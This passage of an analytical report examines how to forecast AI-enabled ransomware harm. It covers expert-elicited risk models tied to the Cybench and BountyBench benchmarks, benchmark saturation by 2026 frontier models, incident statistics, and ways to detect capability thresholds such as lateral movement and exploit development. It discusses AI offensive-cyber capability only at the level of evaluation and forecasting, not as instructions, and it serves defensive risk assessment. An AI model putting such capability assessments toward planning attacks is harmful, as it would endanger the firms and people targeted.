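The experts estimated each risk factor at several levels of AI capability, defined by the hardest benchmark task an AI can solve. To forecast the risk from a real model, the team finds the model's level, looks up the estimates for that level and puts them into the risk formula. Murray and colleagues hope the method will eventually support claims such as "a model that scores above X makes it 90 percent certain that yearly damage will exceed $1 billion".

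Developers often publish benchmark scores when they release a model, long before anyone can add up the losses, so even a rough link between scores and harm would give early warning. The method can also predict a threshold before any model crosses it, for example if experts put the chance of success at 10 percent for one capability level and 80 percent for the next.

The forecast then depends on how well the benchmark matches the step. Murray and colleagues considered more than 20 benchmarks, looking for ones that models had not yet solved, that other researchers trusted, and that had fixed scoring and tasks ranked by difficulty. They chose Cybench and BountyBench and tied each factor to one of the two.

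| Factor | Benchmark | The team's reason |
|---|---|---|
| Initial access | BountyBench | Includes attacks on public-facing software |
| Execution | BountyBench | Realistic working environment |
| Privilege escalation | BountyBench | Has tasks aimed at this step |
| Lateral movement | Cybench | No ideal fit; a few puzzles involve several servers |
| Impact | Cybench | Cryptography puzzles resemble encrypting files |
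| Whether the victim pays | Cybench | No ideal fit; the quality of the encryption may matter |
| Number of groups | BountyBench | Relevant to the early steps |
| Attempts per group | BountyBench | Relevant to the early steps |
| Recovery cost | Cybench | Encryption affects how hard it is to recover data |
| Size of ransom | Cybench | Probably little connection with either benchmark |

The team itself doubted the fit for three of the ten factors, including lateral movement. Solving a puzzle on a single server is weak evidence that a model can move across a company's network. MHBench, from Singer and colleagues' work on simulated networks, tests movement between machines much more directly, but the team did not select it.

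A model can rank very differently on even closely related skills. The benchmark EVMBench tests whether AI agents can find flaws in smart contracts, which are programs that hold and transfer cryptocurrency, and separately whether they can exploit them. *Re-Evaluating EVMBench* (2026) reports that Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview came fourth at finding flaws but tenth at exploiting them, while Gemini 3 Pro Preview came last at finding them and fourth at exploiting them. These models are about the same age, though. Skills that differ between rival models may still improve together over several years, and SaferAI's method relies only on that.

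### Placing a real model on the scale

Models sometimes solve hard tasks while failing easier ones, which the scale assumes does not happen. Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved about 99 percent of the easy Cybench puzzles, 50 percent of the medium ones and 14 percent of the hard ones. The BountyBench results were more uneven. The best agent solved five tasks, which the team had ranked 3rd, 5th, 29th, 35th and 41st in difficulty out of 47.

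To turn this into a single level, the team added up the ranks of the tasks the agent had solved, which gives 113. It then counted upwards from the easiest task for as long as the running total of ranks stayed below 113. The ranks from 1 to 14 add up to 105, so the agent counted as able to solve the 14 easiest tasks, although it had solved only two of them, along with three much harder ones. Under the same rule, an agent that solved only the hardest task would count as able to solve the nine easiest. The rule therefore hides uneven ability, so it could conceal the sudden skill at one difficult task that someone looking for a threshold wants to notice.

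The team had to make a second adjustment because the human panel had made estimates for only five tasks per benchmark and the simulated experts for only ten. Where a task had no estimate, the team picked a nearby level.

| Benchmark | Estimated level of late-2025 AI | Level used for the human panel | Level used for the simulated experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybench | 20th of 42 tasks | 11th | 19th |
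| BountyBench | 14th of 47 tasks | 16th | 14th |

The human panel's BountyBench level should have been below 14th. The team ranks the chosen task 13th in its explanation but 16th in its published ranking.

This affects the finding that made lateral movement a candidate for a late threshold. The human panel's estimate for lateral movement with late-2025 AI is based on an AI that can solve only the 11 easiest puzzles, when the real one could solve closer to 20. Its estimate for privilege escalation is based on an AI slightly better than the real one. Rounding in opposite directions probably made lateral movement look less important in late 2025 than the panel's curves implied, and made its later rise look steeper.

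### Where the two benchmarks stand now

Cybench was a useful measure of the best models for about half a year. Anthropic reports in its April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview that the model solved all 35 puzzles the company ran, in all ten trials. Anthropic no longer considers the benchmark informative enough about leading models. According to AI World, the company had already called Cybench saturated in its system card for the earlier Claude Opus 4.6.

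BountyBench is harder to judge because the newest results use a different scoring method. *Antiproof* (Shakevsky, Villa and colleagues, 2026) counted a success whenever an agent's report matched the known flaw. With 30 minutes per target, general-purpose agents running on four models found 27 to 31 of 46 flaws on average. The researchers' own system, which uses purpose-built software to narrow the search for a flaw, found 44. The best earlier result they knew of was 20 percent.

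The score of 44 out of 46 is for matching a report, which is a different test from BountyBench's own, so it is not directly comparable with the 12.5 percent from late 2025. The flaws are also public and may have been in the models' training data. Stanford AIMS Lab's *BountyBench* page covers ten agents and gives only 28 percent of the possible results under the original scoring. The best systems are probably close to saturating BountyBench, but only Cybench is clearly saturated.

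Once a model solves every task, the method gives the same estimates for any better model. Claude Opus 4.6 could already solve nearly all of Cybench with enough tries, yet it turned flaws in the Firefox browser into working attacks only twice in several hundred attempts. Mythos Preview, which performs almost the same on Cybench, did this reliably in Anthropic's later test.

The same problem applies to GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra, the models on either side of the sharpest break of 2026. Both would almost certainly score at the top of Cybench, so a forecast based on Cybench scores would have been the same for both.

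### Comparing the saturation forecast with 2026

Cybench is saturated and BountyBench may be close, so the study's saturation scenario can be compared with what happened in 2026. The simulated experts' most likely values for ransomware against small firms look surprisingly accurate against GuidePoint's counts for the year to the third quarter.

| Forecast change, late-2025 AI to saturation | Recorded change in a year |
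|---|---|
| Number of groups: up 48% | Active groups: up 47% |
| Attempts per group: up 16% | Victims per group: up 19% |

Most of this agreement is probably luck. The forecast covers about a dozen groups that attack small firms in one way, while GuidePoint counts every name on ransomware groups' websites. The simulated experts' plausible range for the number of groups at saturation was five to 64, so many other outcomes would also have fit.

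The second row also compares attempts with victims. The same experts expected a larger share of attempts to succeed, so they forecast a larger rise in completed attacks. Multiplying the most likely values for each step gives a rise by a factor of about 2.2, while the most likely result of the full simulation is a factor of 4.7. GuidePoint's count of victims rose by a factor of 1.75. The experts also expected 30 percent of victims to pay at saturation, but only about a fifth did in Coveware's third-quarter cases.

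An overestimate is unsurprising, because the saturation case assumes unrestricted access to such a model, which few criminals have had in 2026. It is also too early to compare total losses, because the year has not ended.

Murray and colleagues suggest a modest test for their models: any model that predicts a tenfold rise in damage should be reviewed if yearly estimates of harm show no effect. The simulated experts' forecast passes. The human panel's forecast was in places more than ten times higher, and it would be in doubt if attackers had had free access to the best models all year, but they did not. Passing the test doesn't confirm the link between benchmarks and harm, because anything else that increased ransomware would have produced the same figures.

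A second comparison comes from *SoK* (Lbath, Suri and colleagues, 2026), which analysed a decade of CVE records, the standard public entries for newly disclosed software flaws. The January-to-October total rose from 39,638 in 2025 to 89,749 in 2026. The share rated critical or high rose from 46 percent in 2025 to 56 percent between July and October 2026. In each quarter of 2026, only 2.4 to 2.8 percent of records name an AI system as the finder, but most records name no tool.

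AI may have crossed a threshold in finding flaws, but there is no clear sign of a corresponding change in attacks. For flaws that CISA listed as exploited within 90 days, the median delay between the CVE record and the listing has stayed between two and five days every year since 2022. Lbath and colleagues found no source that attributes a measurable share of intrusions to AI agents. They offer two explanations, and the records are not enough to tell which is right. Defenders may have kept up with more findings, and more severe ones, or attackers may not yet be using these systems at scale or in ways the records capture.

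The listing data are also a weak test of the threshold view. They cover flaws published up to mid-July, before GPT-6 Astra existed. CISA lists a flaw once, however many organisations attackers hit with it, so a campaign on the scale of the PaperCut attacks adds no more to the catalogue than a single break-in would. A large increase in attacks could therefore leave the median delay unchanged.

### How uncertain the estimates are

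With late-2025 AI, the simulated experts' most likely figure for yearly harm to small firms was $103 million, with a 5th to 95th percentile range of $9 million to $1.7 billion. At saturation, the most likely figure was $196 million, with a range of $30 million to $2.9 billion. They therefore forecast that harm will roughly double, but the top of each range is about 100 to 200 times the bottom. The ratio between the two most likely figures may be more reliable than either figure, because many of the same errors affect both.

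Murray and colleagues also calculated how much the range would change if someone knew the true value of one factor. They found that all four factors contribute about equally to the uncertainty. Better evidence about lateral movement, which is only one part of one factor, would therefore hardly narrow the forecast of total harm, but it could still show where a threshold is.

The human experts' estimates became more heavy-tailed as AI capability rose, meaning that they gave more weight to extreme outcomes. The average can then be far from the typical case. If nine forecasts are $100 million and a tenth is $10 billion, the average is about $1.1 billion. The human panel's average lay above the range that contained the middle half of outcomes. The simulated experts' estimates did not become more heavy-tailed, so anyone relying on them alone would miss the extreme outcomes that most worried some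 of the human experts.

Experts also differ in how well they judge their own uncertainty. The SaferAI team checked whether each expert gave wider ranges when their best guess was further from the group's average. The correlation for individual experts ran from 0.08 to 0.8, with an average of 0.38, so a narrow range does not mean the same thing from every expert. One expert gave a value three times lower than the baseline, apparently having overlooked it, and another gave the same answer at every level of AI capability. In a panel of nine, such answers can affect the result.

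However, a confident expert whose forecast is far from the group's may still be right. An expert who correctly foresees a threshold that everyone else has missed would get a low score on this measure.

Averaging forecasts can also hide thresholds that the experts expect. Suppose five experts all think a step's success rate will jump from 10 to 90 percent, but each expects the jump at a different one of five capability levels. The average rises by 16 percentage points per level, from 26 percent at the first to 90 percent at the fifth. Readers would conclude that the panel expected steady progress, although none of its members did. Publishing each expert's curve would prevent this.

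### One broad question or many narrow ones

Fabien Roger thinks estimates of total harm would be better if experts saw everything known about a new model and directly estimated how much damage it would do in a year. Roger doubts that benchmark scores are very informative about the potential impact of a model like Mythos Preview, and the saturation of Cybench supports that doubt.

SaferAI replies that experts find narrow questions easier to reason about. The team cites a standard textbook on expert judgement, which argues that breaking a question into parts gives better answers and bases this on three studies from 1988 to 1996. The team also wants to know where risk comes from so that defenders and evaluators can set priorities, and a single figure for total harm cannot show them this. It concedes that the benefit of asking narrow questions may be lost when a simple model combines the answers.

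Roger's sharpest objection is that experts who agree on the narrow questions but disagree about total harm must disagree about how the parts fit together, and that the organisers hide this disagreement by choosing one model for everyone. SaferAI answers that experts asked a broad question may be imagining different attacks, so their disagreement may have nothing to do with how dangerous AI is.

A third possibility is that small differences compound. If one expert puts each of nine steps at 60 percent and another puts each at 72 percent, they seem to agree fairly well on each question. But their estimates for the whole attack are 1.0 and 5.2 percent, a fivefold difference, even though they accept the same model. Disagreement about the total is therefore weaker evidence against the model than Roger suggests.

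Roger's point about what the narrow questions leave out is stronger. No question about a single step covers new kinds of attack that only AI makes possible, or the benefit when defenders use the same models to find their own flaws. An expert asked to estimate total harm can at least try to allow for these. That estimate can also be checked against later losses, whereas hardly anyone records how often attackers succeed at lateral movement.

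Neither side has tested its method against outcomes. SaferAI would like to ask both narrow and broad questions and use the answers to the broad ones to find where its models are unrealistic, but it has lacked the time and money. In forecasting thresholds, narrow questions can locate a jump, and broad ones can suggest whether it would matter once everyone has reacted to it.

### Thresholds that use several kinds of evidence

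Jackson and colleagues, at the University of California, Berkeley, propose a way to set risk thresholds without relying on a single benchmark. They want thresholds to be clear, evidence-based and quantitative, so that developers can tell when a model is getting close to one. They use a Bayesian network, a diagram in which each point is an uncertain quantity and each arrow shows that one quantity depends on another. The network can combine test results, reports of real attacks and expert judgement, and new evidence about one quantity changes the estimates of others.

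SaferAI's risk models are also Bayesian networks, but simpler ones that calculate forwards from a benchmark score to harm. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that their networks can't be used to answer some questions, such as how likely an attacker is to succeed at one step given success at another.

Suppose an analyst sees a 50 percent chance that criminals are using capable AI at scale. The analyst believes that delays between disclosure and attack would be 30 percent likely to stay unchanged if they are, and 90 percent likely if they are not. On learning that delays have not changed, the analyst should lower the probability of large-scale use to 25 percent. If the NCSC then reports a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks, and the analyst considers such a report 80 percent likely with large-scale use and 20 percent likely without it, the probability should rise to 57 percent.

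The result is only as accurate as the invented probabilities, and the calculation treats the two pieces of evidence as independent. A network also misses any route to harm that its builders left out. However, people who reach different conclusions can see which number they disagree about. Jackson and colleagues worked through their approach for phishing, where attackers deceive people into giving them access, and did not propose a single definitive threshold. It is unclear whether the approach would work for lateral movement, a step that is poorly measured.

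### Two forecasts that agree until they don't

The firm with a well-divided network shows why a forecaster needs more than one extrapolation. Suppose lateral movement there succeeds 5 percent of the time with the first generation of AI, 6 percent with the second, and 7.2 percent with the third, which is today's. Under a smooth assumption, the rate keeps rising by a fifth with each generation. Under a jump assumption, it rises the same way until the fifth generation, which can find unknown flaws in the firm's internal barriers and raises the rate to 65 percent, the same as in an undivided network. The other eight steps stay at their baseline values.

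| AI generation | Lateral movement, smooth | Successful attacks out of 2,000 | Lateral movement, jump | Successful attacks out of 2,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 5% | 10 | 5% | 10 |
| Second | 6% | 12 | 6% | 12 |
| Third (today) | 7.2% | 14 | 7.2% | 14 |
| Fourth | 8.6% | 17 | 8.6% | 17 |
| Fifth | 10.4% | 20 | 65% | 128 |

Both assumptions fit the first three generations exactly and give the same forecast for the fourth, so past success rates cannot show which is right. A forecaster who gives the jump a 20 percent chance would expect about 42 successful attacks in the fifth generation, twice the smooth forecast, but neither assumption leads to 42. Publishing both forecasts with their probabilities is more useful, because a firm might accept 20 successful attacks but not 128.

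Forecasters should predict the success rate for lateral movement rather than its share of total uplift, because that share also depends on progress at every other step. Analysts can calculate the shares afterwards.

In spring 2026, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 exceeded AISI's trend for cyber tasks. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) notes the sceptics' point that GPT-5.5 performed about as well as Mythos Preview on a range of cyber benchmarks. Two companies reaching similar levels at about the same time suggests that the advance did not depend on one company's discovery, but forecasters cannot infer from this how large the next advance will be.

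Choosing between the two assumptions requires evidence about the ability that would cause the jump. At the divided firm, an evaluator should test whether models can find flaws in the products that enforce its barriers, and record how far they get. *ExploitBench* (2026) measures progress in a similar way on a different target, the V8 engine that runs web code in Google's Chrome browser. It grades models by the stage they reach on each of 41 known flaws. All nine models tested reached the flawed code in at least 38 cases. Of the eight that were publicly available, seven never got past the same later stage, and GPT-5.5 passed it once. Mythos Preview, which was not public, ran code of its choice on 18 of the 41 flaws. A pass-or-fail score would have put the eight public models near zero without showing which barrier stopped them. Grading by stage identifies that barrier, and Mythos Preview's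 result shows that a model could pass it.

Direct tests also need enough runs. A model that would succeed 26 percent of the time has about a 5 percent chance of failing ten times in a row, so ten failures do not show that an ability is absent. Ruling out a success rate above 1 percent with 95 percent confidence takes about 300 runs without a success. The runs also need to be varied. Anthropic's Firefox test had 250 trials, but almost every successful run by Mythos Preview relied on the same two flaws, so the test gave narrower evidence than 250 varied runs would have.

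Incidents are a slower check. In the example, a rise from 14 to 17 successful attacks could easily be chance, and a rise from 20 to 128 would be obvious only after the threshold had been crossed. Attacks that get as far as an internal barrier and fail there would be a better early sign, because an increase in them means the other steps have stopped protecting the firm. However, investigators seldom publish such cases.

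It is easier to forecast when other people will get an ability that a restricted model already has. Lbath and colleagues note that GLM 5.3, which anyone can download, came out four months after Anthropic's partners got Mythos Preview. In Anthropic's comparison, GLM 5.3 developed complete working attacks in 12 percent of 410 attempts, against 14 percent for Mythos Preview. Across 12 security benchmarks, open models tend to match closed ones after about eight months. When a test shows a restricted model getting past a barrier, defenders therefore have roughly four to eight months' warning before others are likely to have the same ability. That is a short time for fixing software. At the Zero Day Initiative, a large programme for reporting flaws to software makers, the median time from report to fix has been 96 to 119 days every year since 2016, and customers still have to install the fix after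 that.
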